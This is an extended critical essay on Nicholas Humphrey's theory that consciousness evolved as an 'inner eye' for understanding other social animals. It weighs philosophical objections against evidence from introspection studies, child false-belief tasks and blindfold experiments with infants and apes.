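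Humphrey thought that a person must generally have had a feeling before they can attribute it to someone else. He applied this to vision too, predicting that a monkey born with Helen's brain damage would struggle to grasp that other monkeys can see. Young animals would therefore benefit from having a wide range of feelings early in life, before mistakes about their companions become harmful. In the 1978 paper he proposed three ways evolution had arranged this.

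Play is the most plausible way for an animal to learn about feelings. A child playing hide-and-seek feels anxiety, excitement and disappointment at little risk, and can later recognise them when they matter. But animals play because they enjoy it, so play won't teach them much about grief or jealousy. Humphrey suggested that parents fill this gap by making their children suffer. On a train to Cambridge he had watched a woman insist to her four-year-old daughter that she was not the girl's mother, until the girl cried. He thought the woman cruel at the time but later wondered whether she had taught the girl how it feels to be mystified and scared. As an example from other species, he noted that mothers grow harsher around weaning, but he admitted that there were other theories. One is that a mother has to save her milk and strength for her next offspring.

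Dreams can produce feelings that the dreamer has not yet had in waking life. A man who dreams that a crocodile is chasing him feels real fear, because he only has to believe in the crocodile to be afraid of it. Humphrey kept this idea long after he had given up much of the rest. In *Dreaming as play*, Humphrey (2000) argued that learning to deal with danger is only a small part of what dreams offer, and that it is more important to discover what unfamiliar states of mind are like.

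He also expected culture to serve the same purpose, through sports, initiation rites and stories. This led to a testable prediction that people who have been through a brutal initiation would understand others better than members of the same society who have not. He reported no data. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because people who go through an initiation together may also spend more time together afterwards.

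A brief version of an experience may not teach someone what the real thing is like. Humphrey's father once went without food for a week to learn how a starving peasant feels, but Storr doubted that he learned much. A man who fasts by choice knows that he can eat whenever he likes, so he may learn about hunger and still know very little about the fear of starving.

### Which animals would need an inner eye?

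The more an animal can learn by watching from outside, the less it needs to look inward. This probably explains why Humphrey's list of conscious species grew shorter between 1978 and 1987. In 1978 he counted a complex social life as good evidence of consciousness. By 1982 he thought the behaviourist's method was probably still enough for most social animals other than humans, and perhaps for all of them.

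The shorter list eventually helped turn Humphrey against the theory. In *The Thick Moment* (1996), he recalls being unable to convince even himself that a rabbit in pain, or a baby crying for its mother, lacked consciousness just because it could not introspect.

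## Does the argument explain why the states must be conscious?

Humphrey's argument gives a reason for a social animal to have access to its own mental states, but it doesn't explain why those states should feel like anything. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A state is access conscious if its owner can use it to reason, speak and decide what to do. A woman whose body is short of food has access to her hunger if she can use that fact when she plans her afternoon or wonders why her sister is in the larder. The gnawing feeling in her stomach is phenomenal consciousness, the aspect of consciousness that makes it so hard to explain.

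In his early work, Humphrey doubted that feeling ever occurs without reflection, and he gave his reasons in the discussion that Josephson and Ramachandran printed. He argued that a creature unable to reflect on a raw sensation could not notice it, remember it or think about it. He suspected that raw sensations had evolved only to give reflection something to work on. But this assumes that reflection needs felt states to work on, and most objections to his theory are based on doubts about that assumption.

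### Why see red?

V. S. Ramachandran, a physiologist and one of the volume's editors, accepted that having felt pain or hunger helps a person deal with someone else who feels them, but he could not see how this applied to neutral sensations such as red. If a man reliably says "red" when light of a certain wavelength reaches his eyes, other people can talk to him about colours whether or not he experiences any. Ramachandran therefore asked why our response to red isn't as unconscious as the narrowing of the pupil in bright light. He told Humphrey that he seemed to have produced "a theory of emotions rather than a theory of consciousness".

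Humphrey conceded that his hypothesis suited emotions and motives better than neutral cases such as sight, which he had not fully thought through. For sight, he relied on his prediction that anyone without visual sensations would be slow to grasp that others can see. He pointed out that zoologists had found it hard to accept that fish can sense electric fields and birds magnetic ones, since humans have no such experiences. He thought the idea that people influence one another through chemical signals seems strange for the same reason.

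These examples support only the claim that lacking a sense delays its discovery in others, since zoologists did discover the electric sense without having it. Another of Humphrey's examples counts against him. In his symposium paper, he observed that he could always find his left thumb with his eyes closed, although he could identify no sensation that told him where it was. He "just knew". Yet nobody finds it hard to believe that other people know where their own thumbs are. If we can understand this about others without relying on a sensation of our own, we might understand sight in the same way. Even if Humphrey is right about sight, he has given a use for knowing that one sees, but not for the redness of red.

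### Snap, beetles and scissors

Vesey's complaint that nobody can acquire a concept by looking inward was part of a broader argument in his symposium paper. Following Wittgenstein, he pointed out that we have to observe a man to find out that he is expecting a visitor, but the man doesn't find out by observing himself. If a woman says "I hope you'll come to the dance" and her friend asks whether she is sure, the friend is questioning her sincerity, not her skill at recognising hope. Vesey concluded that such remarks do not report an inner process.

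He illustrated this with a telepathic Martian who watches children play snap, a card game in which players race to call "snap" when two cards match. The Martian tries to work out what the word refers to. It can't be a feeling of triumph, because a child who calls it a second too late feels disappointed. It doesn't seem to describe the matching cards either, because the slower child gets upset instead of agreeing when the other says it. The Martian goes home baffled, because calling "snap" is a move in the game and doesn't refer to anything.

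If all talk about the mind were like this, the inner eye would have nothing to observe. But the argument is more convincing for hoping than for pain. The physicist Donald MacKay replied that people can lie about their experiences, so there must be a fact about whether they had them. Josephson suggested that words might reflect the state of the nervous system much as the colour of a hot object reflects its temperature. Self-reports would then be informative even if the speaker could not observe his nervous system directly. They would not require feeling either, since a hot object glows without feeling anything.

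Humphrey's answer to Wittgenstein raises the same difficulty. Wittgenstein had imagined that everyone keeps something called a "beetle" in a box that nobody else can look into. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing, without affecting how people use the word. In 1982 Humphrey objected that Wittgenstein had chosen a thing with no obvious use. If everyone's box contained a "pair of scissors" instead, one pair might be brass and another steel, but they would all have to cut to be scissors.

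This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that inner states play no part in explaining behaviour. However, only the cutting matters in it, and the blade could be made of anything that holds an edge. By the same reasoning, hunger could be any state that links missed meals to looking for food, including one that nobody feels. The example of the reddening liquid in the glass kettle has the same consequence. Humphrey answers Wittgenstein by giving inner states a role in producing behaviour, and this leaves less for the feeling itself to explain.

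### Imitation and the driver's left foot

Barlow agreed that people often can't understand a behaviour until they have been through something similar. But he thought they then understand it by a kind of imitation. He suggested that just as we can copy a movement we see, our feelings can copy the emotion behind another person's behaviour, without any conscious search of our own minds. Humphrey's point that we can explain a man's crying without feeling his pain shows that understanding doesn't always require imitation, but not that it requires a conscious search.

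An example in Barlow's symposium paper suggests that a brain can model something without an inner eye. Drivers learn to press the clutch down hard with the left foot and let it up gently. Most don't realize they have learned this until they brake with the same foot in an automatic car and stamp on the pedal. Their brains have formed a model of what the car requires, which guides their actions even though they can't introspect it. A brain might model a companion's moods in the same way, perhaps by drawing on its own reactions, without making any of this available to introspection.

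### An unconscious self-monitor

An animal's brain could contain a device that registers when the animal's energy is low and records what causes this state and what the animal does next. The brain could then apply the same pattern to the animal's companions. If they worked in much the same way, the animal would have everything Humphrey's argument requires, but the argument does not imply that it would feel hungry. Humphrey now accepts that access can exist without feeling. In the New Philosopher interview, he says that an insentient machine could have access to its own mental states and that he is sure this already happens.

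The philosophers Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger defend a general version of this point. They call it conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity we perform consciously could in principle be performed without consciousness. Their paper *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (1995) was a reply to Todd Moody, who had imagined a planet of zombies, beings as intelligent as we are but who experience nothing. Moody thought that zombies could learn our words for mental states if they grew up among us, but that they could never have invented such words on their own.

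Flanagan and Polger describe how zombies might come to talk about seeing and dreaming. The zombies detect trees with light sensors but sometimes walk into them, so they learn to shout warnings, and they come to call it "seeing" when a zombie's sensors point the right way. Their speech centres stay active while they recharge at night, and in the morning they report the resulting stories, which they call "dreams". These reports might help other zombies predict how the dreamer will behave that day. Humphrey gave consciousness a very similar function, but the zombies perform it without any feelings.

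Flanagan and Polger's zombie stories show only what is possible. They present them as accounts of how we might have worked, and they suspect that consciousness does in fact help humans to learn. A mechanical pump can do the work of a heart, but that doesn't mean hearts evolved for some other purpose. So Humphrey doesn't have to show that feeling was the only possible solution. But he does need a reason why animals with felt states would have done better than animals with equally informative unfelt ones, and he didn't have one in 1978 or 1982.

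Other theories have the same gap. Male luna moths fly for miles to reach a female by following chemicals in the air, and Flanagan and Polger asked what a moth would gain if the smell also filled it with lust. They reviewed proposals about pain, lust, learning and the stream of consciousness, and concluded that nobody had yet told a credible story about why consciousness evolved.

Feeling may not have evolved for anything. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, consider whether it is a by-product of traits that natural selection favoured for other reasons. (A spandrel is the roughly triangular space that results from putting two arches side by side.) A by-product can still have effects. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, but its redness makes blushing visible. Polger and Flanagan (2002), in *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism*,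 argue that if some kinds of consciousness are not adaptations, this threatens their ability to cause things less than people suppose.

In his introduction to the symposium volume, Ramachandran suggested a compromise. Consciousness may have first appeared as an accident of complex brain activity, and natural selection then preserved it because it helped animals make sense of one another. This account would let Humphrey keep his claim that consciousness has a social function, but it would leave the origin of feeling unexplained.

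Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, responded to Flanagan and Polger's challenge. They pointed out that biologists can treat an organ's complex structure as evidence that it is an adaptation even when they don't know what it does. They argued that neuropsychological evidence suggests phenomenal consciousness is complex in this way. If they are right, feeling probably has some function, but this doesn't show that the function is social. It is also hard to be sure that the complexity belongs to the feeling rather than to the mechanisms that give us access to it.

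### What would count against the story?

Humphrey called his 1982 account a just-so story, but he thought it could be tested. If natural selection favoured consciousness, he reasoned, it must have made some outward difference to survival, and scientists should be able to detect that difference. He recalled that a medieval English jury could return the verdict *ignoramus*, "we do not know", or *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know". He thought biologists were entitled only to the first verdict on whether apes and social carnivores are conscious.

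The hypothesis would be weakened if a monkey raised without visual sensations learned as quickly as a normal monkey that other monkeys can see. That would favour the idea that such concepts are innate, since an animal born with the concept of seeing would not need the sensation to acquire it. The hypothesis would also be weakened if people with poor access to their own states predicted others as well as equally intelligent people with good access, or if people turned out to know their own minds only by applying to themselves the methods they use on others.

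An animal that monitored its own states well but came from a long line of solitary animals would be a problem for Humphrey's claim about why the ability evolved. But he now uses a test for feelings that would make such an animal hard to recognise. In the New Philosopher interview, he says that the best evidence that a creature has conscious sensations is that it attributes them to others. This is partly why he is sceptical about octopuses, and he adds that they are not social, so they would have no need to attribute sensations to others. An octopus that felt pain but never thought about another animal's pain would fail this test. Researchers need to measure what an animal knows about itself separately from what it knows about others, or the theory will seem to be confirmed whatever they find.

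Even good tests of this kind would only show whether an animal has access to its own states. Two animals with the same access would make the same predictions about their companions, even if only one of them felt anything.

### Humphrey's later theory

Humphrey came to agree that he had left feeling unexplained. In *A History of the Mind* (1992), he proposed that consciousness consists of having bodily sensations, not of having thoughts about one's thoughts. He later called this "a radically new line", in a passage that Harris quotes in a 2003 review of the book. In this theory, a sensation represents what is happening to the person having it, while a perception represents what is happening in the world. A 1992 Kirkus review gives Humphrey's example of watching the sun set over Cambridge, when he has a sensation of a round patch of redness happening to him and perceives a fiery orb out in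 the galaxy.

Humphrey thinks that sensations began as bodily responses in simple animals, which reacted at the spot where something touched them. As animals evolved, the command signals for these reactions stopped reaching the body's surface. They went instead to points further and further in along the incoming nerve, until they formed a closed loop inside the brain. On this account, feeling red is still an active response to the light, though nobody else can see it. The process would have started in animals with little or no social life, so it could not have begun as a way to understand companions.

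Reviewers disagreed about the theory. Kirkus Reviews called it "amazingly parsimonious". McGinn thought it "a dismal failure" that seemed plausible only because it was obscure and circular, although he blamed the difficulty of the problem more than the author. Harris was much more favourable but warned that readers might be left wondering how an amoeba's consciousness differs from their own. A reviewer of one of Humphrey's books in The New York Review of Books objected to his general strategy of redescribing both experience and brain activity until they seemed to be the same kind of thing. The theory addresses feeling directly, but a loop of nerve signals is as easy to imagine without feeling as a self-monitor is, so the theory still does not explain why the states must be conscious.

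In *Sentience* (2022), Humphrey gave consciousness a social role again. According to Closer To Truth's *Humphrey's Mental Representations and Brain Attractors*, the loops inside the brain became longer-lasting and settled into attractors, patterns of activity to which a system tends to return. The brain may interpret these patterns as having properties such as redness. Natural selection refined them because they gave the animal a phenomenal self, a sense of being someone to whom things happen. In the New Philosopher interview, Humphrey guesses that this began some 200 million years ago, among the ancestors of mammals and birds, when complex social life took off. Feelings supplied concepts such as hunger in the early theory, and in the new one they also create a self, which the animal can use as a model for other selves.

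He has also changed his mind about Helen. When he rewatched his films from the 1960s, he noticed that she sometimes paused and looked from side to side before choosing a path between obstacles. He now thinks that she knew what her eyes were detecting, although she had no visual sensations. This is a more careful description of blindsight, but it weakens his answer to Ramachandran. If Helen had access to her own seeing, she might have been able to understand, without visual sensations, that other monkeys see.

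Humphrey's claims about other animals are also in tension. According to Kirkus Reviews, *Sentience* credits numerous mammals and birds with sentience. Yet he says in the interview that most monkeys probably can't read minds. If monkeys have feelings but don't use them to understand others, their feelings must either do something else or do nothing. He could reply that sentience and mind reading both come in degrees, since he calls humans connoisseurs of consciousness and other animals "relative amateurs".

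A better suggestion is that feeling adds significance, by making things matter to the animal. Humphrey says that blindsight lacks the significance of ordinary sight, and an animal that cares what happens to it might well try harder to stay alive. But an unfelt signal could presumably make an animal try just as hard, as one may in the luna moth.

In *Sentience*, a hostile review, Leonardo complains that Humphrey's book conveys what consciousness feels like but not what it objectively is. He also criticises Humphrey's response to the British government's 2021 decision to recognise lobsters as sentient. Humphrey objected that nobody had shown that lobsters are conscious of pain as humans are, "let alone that lobsters possess a phenomenal self that they mind about". The second requirement is demanding, since a lobster might be in pain without having such a self.

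## Does self-knowledge come first, or is it mindreading turned inward?

If Humphrey is right, self-knowledge has to come first, because people learn about states such as hunger and jealousy in themselves and then apply what they have learned to others. But people might instead understand their own minds with the same methods they use on everyone else, in which case introspection could not have made mindreading possible. The evidence points to a mixture, since people seem to have direct access to their sensations but often have to work out their reasons much as an onlooker would.

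### Three accounts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks self-knowledge comes first. In his version of simulation theory, a woman who wonders how her brother will react to missing a train imagines missing it herself, notices how she feels in response, and attributes that feeling to him. If she couldn't tell whether she felt annoyed or relieved, she would have nothing to attribute. If Goldman is right, children should recognise a mental state in themselves at least as early as they recognise it in others, and anyone who lost the ability to introspect should get worse at reading other people. But Robert Gordon, also a simulation theorist, thinks we can simulate others without first recognising any state of our own.

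The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Alison Gopnik argue that knowledge of other minds comes first, or at least that self-knowledge does not. They think we use one set of concepts to explain everyone's behaviour, including our own. Gopnik thinks children build this theory of the mind from evidence, rather as scientists do, while Carruthers thinks much of it is innate. On either account, people should make the same kinds of mistakes about themselves as about others. Gopnik explains why self-knowledge still feels direct by comparing it to expertise. A chess master seems simply to see that a king is in danger, although this takes years of learning.

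Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose separate mechanisms for knowing one's own mind and for reading other people's. When a man believes that it is raining, a simple monitor in his mind takes that belief and produces another, "I believe that it is raining". The monitor needs no knowledge of how beliefs affect behaviour. He uses different, more complicated machinery to work out what other people believe. If so, either ability could fail while the other stayed intact, and researchers dispute whether autism provides such a case.

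Goldman's account fits the inner eye hypothesis best. The monitor Nichols and Stich describe would give an animal knowledge of its own mind, but they give no reason to think it evolved to predict companions' behavior. The view Carruthers and Gopnik share conflicts directly with Humphrey's. Some of Carruthers's critics prefer a compromise, in which one mechanism handles both self and others but receives information about the self that it can't get about anyone else.

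### Carruthers's evolutionary argument

Carruthers and Humphrey start from the same premise, that social animals gain a great deal by predicting one another. Carruthers concludes that mindreading evolved for use on others. An animal with this ability could then apply it to itself with little further adaptation. It would also have plenty of evidence, since it is always present when it acts and has access to its own perceptions and mental images. *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) argues that these perceptions and images are all we introspect, and that we learn about our own beliefs, decisions and intentions by interpreting ourselves, quickly and unconsciously.

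Carruthers adds that accounts on which we can introspect such attitudes make evolutionary predictions that the data don't support. If natural selection had built a special mechanism for observing our own thinking, we should be good at using it, for example to catch mistakes in our reasoning. And if self-knowledge came before mindreading, some animals should know their own minds without being able to read other minds.

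Rhesus monkeys may be such animals. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported an experiment in which monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, faced a memory test that they could sometimes decline for a less attractive reward. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not avoid, as if they knew when they remembered. Carruthers doubts that such results require self-knowledge. A faint memory might make a monkey hesitate without the monkey representing that its memory is faint, just as a thirsty animal can drink without thinking about its thirst.

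Even if Hampton's monkeys do know when they remember, this would only partly help Humphrey. It would show that self-knowledge can exist without much mindreading, but also suggest that self-knowledge has uses other than understanding companions, such as deciding when to look for more information.

Carruthers's argument is plausible but not decisive. It is simpler to suppose that evolution produced one mechanism instead of two, but evolution often produces untidy results. Carruthers also has to answer Humphrey's question about where the first mindreaders got their concepts. He says they inherited them, a possibility Humphrey never ruled out. The argument also assumes that natural selection shaped mindreading, which psychologists who think children learn it from their culture would deny.

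### How people explain their own choices

In the 1970s, social psychologists began to test whether people know why they do things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

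People also reported influences that were not there. In another of their studies, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have made the passage more moving for them too.

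The most important part of the evidence is the similarity between people's reports about their own judgments and other people's predictions. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect someone's judgment.

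The two groups gave almost the same answers, with average estimates that correlated at between .77 and .99, where 1 is a perfect match. Both groups were also accurate about intelligence. The women's explanations correlated at .94 with the real effects, and the observers' guesses at .98. For the other three ratings, the women's explanations were close to useless, with correlations of −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on shared theories about what usually affects people. They proposed that a correct explanation should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which is a good test of privileged access and one that the women failed.

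One reason for caution is that each correlation compares group averages for only five details, so it could hide the fact that some women knew what had swayed them personally. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the women had some access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. Finally, someone who suspects that the position of a stocking influenced her may not want to say so.

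Choice blindness experiments avoid the problem with averages because they can expose a mistaken explanation in a single person. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed at once on only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike.

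Participants were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining choices they had. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so it can't have been the reason for their choice. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, such as a smile when the woman in front of them looked solemn. So some trace of the real choice could survive the switch, but the participants' confidence did not indicate which explanations were true.

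### Causes and feelings

A defender of Humphrey can reply that these experiments concern the causes of behaviour, not current feelings. A man may know that he prefers the stockings on the right without knowing why. Someone holding a substituted photograph may be right that she now finds the face attractive. Nisbett and Wilson accept much of this. They write that a person knows what he is attending to and what his current sensations are, and that almost everyone would say he knows his emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does.

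Some of their evidence nevertheless concerns feelings. Philip Zimbardo and colleagues asked people to take a second series of painful electric shocks, giving some a good reason and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned better during the second series and showed weaker skin responses, as if the shocks now hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson interpret this as a failure to report a changed state. But the participants may have been correct that their pain had not changed, and something else may have affected their skin responses and learning.

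The reply therefore protects knowledge of feelings fairly well, but Humphrey's introspectionist also has to know what brings a feeling on and what it makes him do, because he applies those connections to his neighbours. In the experiments, people often had the feeling but were wrong about the connections.

Their mistaken theories didn't help them predict others either. Humphrey could accept an inaccurate inner picture as long as it gave good predictions, but the observers in the job study used much the same theory as the women and failed to predict what would make the women like the applicant.

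However, the agreement between the two groups shows only that people use similar theories for themselves and others, not that they learn about others first. The observers might have learned from their own experience that good grades make an applicant seem intelligent, and Humphrey would expect them to apply this to the women.

### What children know about themselves

Child development seems to offer a more direct test of whether self-knowledge or mindreading comes first. In the most useful task, an experimenter shows a child a crayon box and asks what is inside. The child says "crayons", and the experimenter opens the box to reveal birthday candles. The experimenter then asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think is there, and what the child thought was there before the box was opened. Many three-year-olds answer "candles" to both questions.

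In a 2001 meta-analysis, Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the results of earlier studies to compare how well children understand their own false beliefs and other people's. They had 117 sets of results about children's own beliefs and 118 comparable sets about other people's. Performance improved with age in almost the same way on both. They argued that this was a problem for simulation theories that give priority to self-knowledge, because a child who learns about belief from her own case should pass the question about herself first.

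A larger analysis, *Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023), found a small difference. It combined 244 sets of results from 91 papers and datasets, then separately examined 1,231 children tested in Sobel's own laboratory. Younger three-year-olds did better on the question about themselves, while older four-year-olds did better on the question about someone else. In Sobel's simulations, only about one in ten studies with 30 children in each of two age groups detected this change with age, and fewer than half did even with 200 in each group.

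The early advantage is what Goldman would expect, but it doesn't require introspection, because the child has just said "crayons" aloud and may simply remember saying it. The later disadvantage doesn't count strongly against introspection, because the question is about a past belief. Sobel suggests that once children understand they have changed their minds, they have to reconstruct what they used to think, and knowing about the candles gets in the way. Adults have the same difficulty. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people changed their opinions after writing essays against their own views, then reported having held the new opinions a week earlier.

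A fairer test would ask children what they know now. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape from Metaignorance*, ran such a test with 92 children aged three to seven. Some children saw which object went into a box, and some had no idea what it could be. Even three-year-olds could say whether they knew what was inside. In a third version, children saw two objects but not which one the experimenter put in the box. Only children older than five could then judge their own knowledge correctly, while younger ones tended to say that they knew.

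The third version is difficult for anyone who answers "Do I know?" by checking whether a possible answer comes to mind. A child who has seen a toy car and a toy duck can easily think of something that might be in the box. To realise that she doesn't know which toy it is, she has to consider whether what she saw was enough to know. That looks more like interpretation than reading off a state of knowledge.

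Young children might misunderstand the word "know". Perner (2011) raised this possibility in *Metacognition of Ignorance* and asked whether animal studies could help settle it. Misunderstanding a word could not explain the behavior of Hampton's monkeys, for instance. Ordinary conversation also provides some evidence that children become aware of their own ignorance early. Sobel cites a 2017 study by Paul Harris and colleagues in which two- and three-year-olds said "I don't know" more often than they told someone else "You don't know". This might show early self-knowledge, though a toddler could also learn to say "I don't know" whenever no answer comes to mind.

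*Knowing minds* (Kloo, 2020) linked early skill at taking other people's perspectives to later insight into one's own knowledge. This link fits the accounts of Carruthers and Gopnik, but a general improvement in reasoning or language could also produce it. Carruthers argues that data from childhood don't help us choose between the accounts. That is a little too strong. The data don't show that understanding of others comes first, but they do count against the simple idea that children understand their own beliefs well and then extend this understanding to others.

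### Which parts of the hypothesis survive?

Humphrey's argument holds up best for hunger, pain and other bodily feelings. Even Carruthers accepts that people can introspect perceptual states, which include Humphrey's most convincing examples. A man who feels hungry before each trip to the larder has evidence that nobody else has, though he still has to notice that the feeling and the trips go together, and he may need help to do so. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman in which people missed strong patterns they did not expect and saw expected patterns that did not exist. An animal born with a rough expectation that hunger leads to eating would learn from its own case much faster, so introspection may work best alongside the innate knowledge that Humphrey set aside.

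The argument is weaker for beliefs, intentions and reasons. If Carruthers is right, Humphrey knew even his own disbelief only by interpreting himself, so introspection could not have given him the concept he applied to Repin's painting. Jealousy is probably a mixed case, because it involves an unpleasant feeling, which a person can introspect, and a belief about a rival, which he may have to infer.

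This leaves room for a more modest hypothesis, that early social animals could already predict one another to some extent by watching, and that access to their own feelings made them better at it. Natural selection could then have favoured that access for a social reason, as Humphrey claimed. But introspection would have improved an existing ability to read others, so we would still need to explain how that ability began.

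## Must one have had an experience to understand it in others?

People, at least, probably don't need to have had an experience to understand it in others. Adults who have never seen know a great deal about sight, and people who have never felt pain can usually tell when someone else is in pain. But first-hand experience seems to help when there is little other information. Playing with a piece of cloth for a few minutes can change what an infant expects of a blindfolded adult, and something similar may be true of apes.

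### The monkey that never saw

Humphrey thought that having a feeling once could be enough to understand it in others. In the paper that Josephson and Ramachandran published, he suggested that a celibate monk who made love just once would understand the Song of Solomon far better, whereas watching twenty couples in a park would teach him very little. Humphrey's mother seems to have believed something similar. When his young sister swallowed twenty plum stones, his mother swallowed thirty to understand the girl's symptoms.

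The case of Helen, the monkey without a visual cortex, suggested a stricter test. *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (Humphrey, 1974) described her as having lost "focal vision" but kept "ambient vision". Roughly, she could find her way around by sight but was poor at examining what was in front of her. This describes what she could do with her eyes. Humphrey said in 1978 that his further claim, that she had no visual sensations, was a hunch.

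Helen could not be used to test Humphrey's theory, because she lost her visual cortex as an adult and might have remembered what seeing was like. He therefore made his prediction about a monkey that had the same operation soon after birth. He expected it to learn to judge distances, recognise objects and find its way about, and to seem quite normal as long as it lived alone. Its handicap would appear only among other monkeys, because it would be "blind to the idea that another monkey can see".

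In the discussion after his talk, Humphrey claimed only that someone without visual sensations would be slow to understand sight. A single person who understood sight without having had visual sensations would refute his original prediction. Testing the weaker claim would require comparing how quickly people or animals learn with and without the sensations.

Nobody seems to have raised such a monkey. Instead, researchers have given infants and animals with normal sight a new experience of seeing or not seeing, then checked whether they expect others to be affected in the same way. These experiments can show that a creature uses its own experience as a guide to others, but not that it would have had no idea of sight without sensations of its own.

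### Why goggles?

An animal that seems to know what others can see may only be following a rule about their behaviour, for example that people go to food when their eyes are open and their bodies face it. The dispute over chimpanzees and hidden food raises the same possibility.

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment to get around this problem, drawing partly on a 1975 doctoral thesis about children. As Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, an animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from the outside except for their colour, and finds that it can see through only one pair. Then it meets someone wearing one of the pairs. It has never watched anyone behave in goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about what people in red goggles do. If it treats the wearer of the opaque pair as unable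 to see, it must have drawn on its own experience.

The test leaves open some explanations that don't involve attributing minds to others. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues discuss the objection that an animal might learn from the goggles only that the red pair blocks a line of sight, as a wall does. It could then apply what it already knows about how others behave near walls. This is a good reason not to conclude that the animal attributes an inner experience to anyone. But the animal would still have relied on its own experience, because it could only have learned about the red goggles by trying to look through them.

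### Infants and blindfolds

Infants understand closed eyes before they understand blindfolds. At 10 to 12 months, they follow an adult's gaze when she turns towards a toy with her eyes open, but not when she turns with her eyes closed. Yet 12-month-olds also follow the turn of an adult wearing a blindfold, as if she could see through it. In *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, Meltzoff and Brooks suspected that this was because infants often shut their own eyes but have little experience of blindfolds. In 2008 they reported two experiments that gave infants that experience.

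In one experiment, 96 infants aged 12 months played with pieces of black cloth. For a third of the infants, the experimenter repeatedly held an opaque cloth in front of their eyes while they were looking at a toy. Another third played the same game with a cloth that had a window cut in it, and the rest only handled the opaque cloth on a table. The experimenter then put on a blindfold and turned her head towards one of two toys, four times. Infants gained a point each time they looked first at the toy she was facing and lost a point each time they looked first at the other, for a total between −4 and 4. Infants whose view the cloth had blocked averaged 0.12, compared with 0.69 for those who had looked through a window and 0.56 for those who had only handled the cloth.

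In the other experiment, Meltzoff and Brooks tried to teach infants something they would not have learned at home. By 18 months, infants no longer follow the gaze of a person in a blindfold. The experiment tested 72 infants of this age, a third of whom were given a trick cloth that looked opaque but could be seen through up close. These infants leaned backwards and forwards to explore how it worked. When the adult then put on a blindfold, their gaze-following scores averaged 1.04, compared with 0.12 for infants who had played with an opaque cloth held before their eyes and 0.33 for those who had not held up either cloth to look through. This result is more impressive because it goes against what the infants would normally have believed. They had never seen how an adult behaves in such a blindfold, and they couldn't see their own faces behind the cloth, so they can't simply have matched what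 they saw her do to what they had seen themselves do.

But the effects were fairly small. Even the infants with the trick cloth often failed to follow the adult's head, and the type of experience accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores at 18 months and 7% at 12 months. *Experience with visual barriers and its effects on subsequent gaze-following* (D'Entremont and Morgan, 2006), an earlier experiment with 30 infants, found that 12- and 13-month-olds reliably followed a blindfolded adult unless they had learned for themselves that the blindfold blocked their sight. But the infants followed an adult in a headband most of all, and D'Entremont and Morgan thought their results gave only weak support to simulation theories.

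It is also unclear what the infants learned. They may have attributed their own experience of not seeing to the adult, or they may have learned only that nobody can see through this kind of cloth. Meltzoff and Brooks are most sympathetic to the idea that infants learn how a viewer, a barrier and an object have to be arranged for the viewer to see the object. The same rule applies to the infant and to everyone else. An infant who uses it has learned from her own case, but she doesn't have to imagine what not seeing is like for the adult. She wouldn't need visual sensations to learn the rule either. An infant with blindsight could learn it if she could tell when she was getting information through her eyes and when she wasn't.

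Infants may be able to learn such things by watching, too. Meltzoff and Brooks proposed showing them a blindfolded adult who either fumbles for objects or handles them with ease, and thought infants could probably work out from this whether she could see. An earlier dispute about reaching makes this plausible. Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds Velcro mittens that toys stuck to, and found that the infants then treated an adult's reach as aimed at a particular toy. The infants seemed to have learned this from their own actions, but Szilvia Biro and Alan Leslie got much the same effect by letting infants watch a Velcro-tipped rod pick up toys.

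### Can infants predict a mistake?

In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues used trick blindfolds to test whether infants would also predict what someone would do after missing an event. They gave 36 infants aged 18 months experience with either an opaque blindfold or a see-through one that looked identical. All then watched the same film, in which a puppet put a toy in a box, a woman put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. The woman then removed the blindfold and was about to reach through one of two windows. Of the 18 infants who had experienced the opaque blindfold, 14 looked first at the window above the box where the toy had been, as if they expected her to search there. Only 6 of the 18 who had experienced the see-through one did so.

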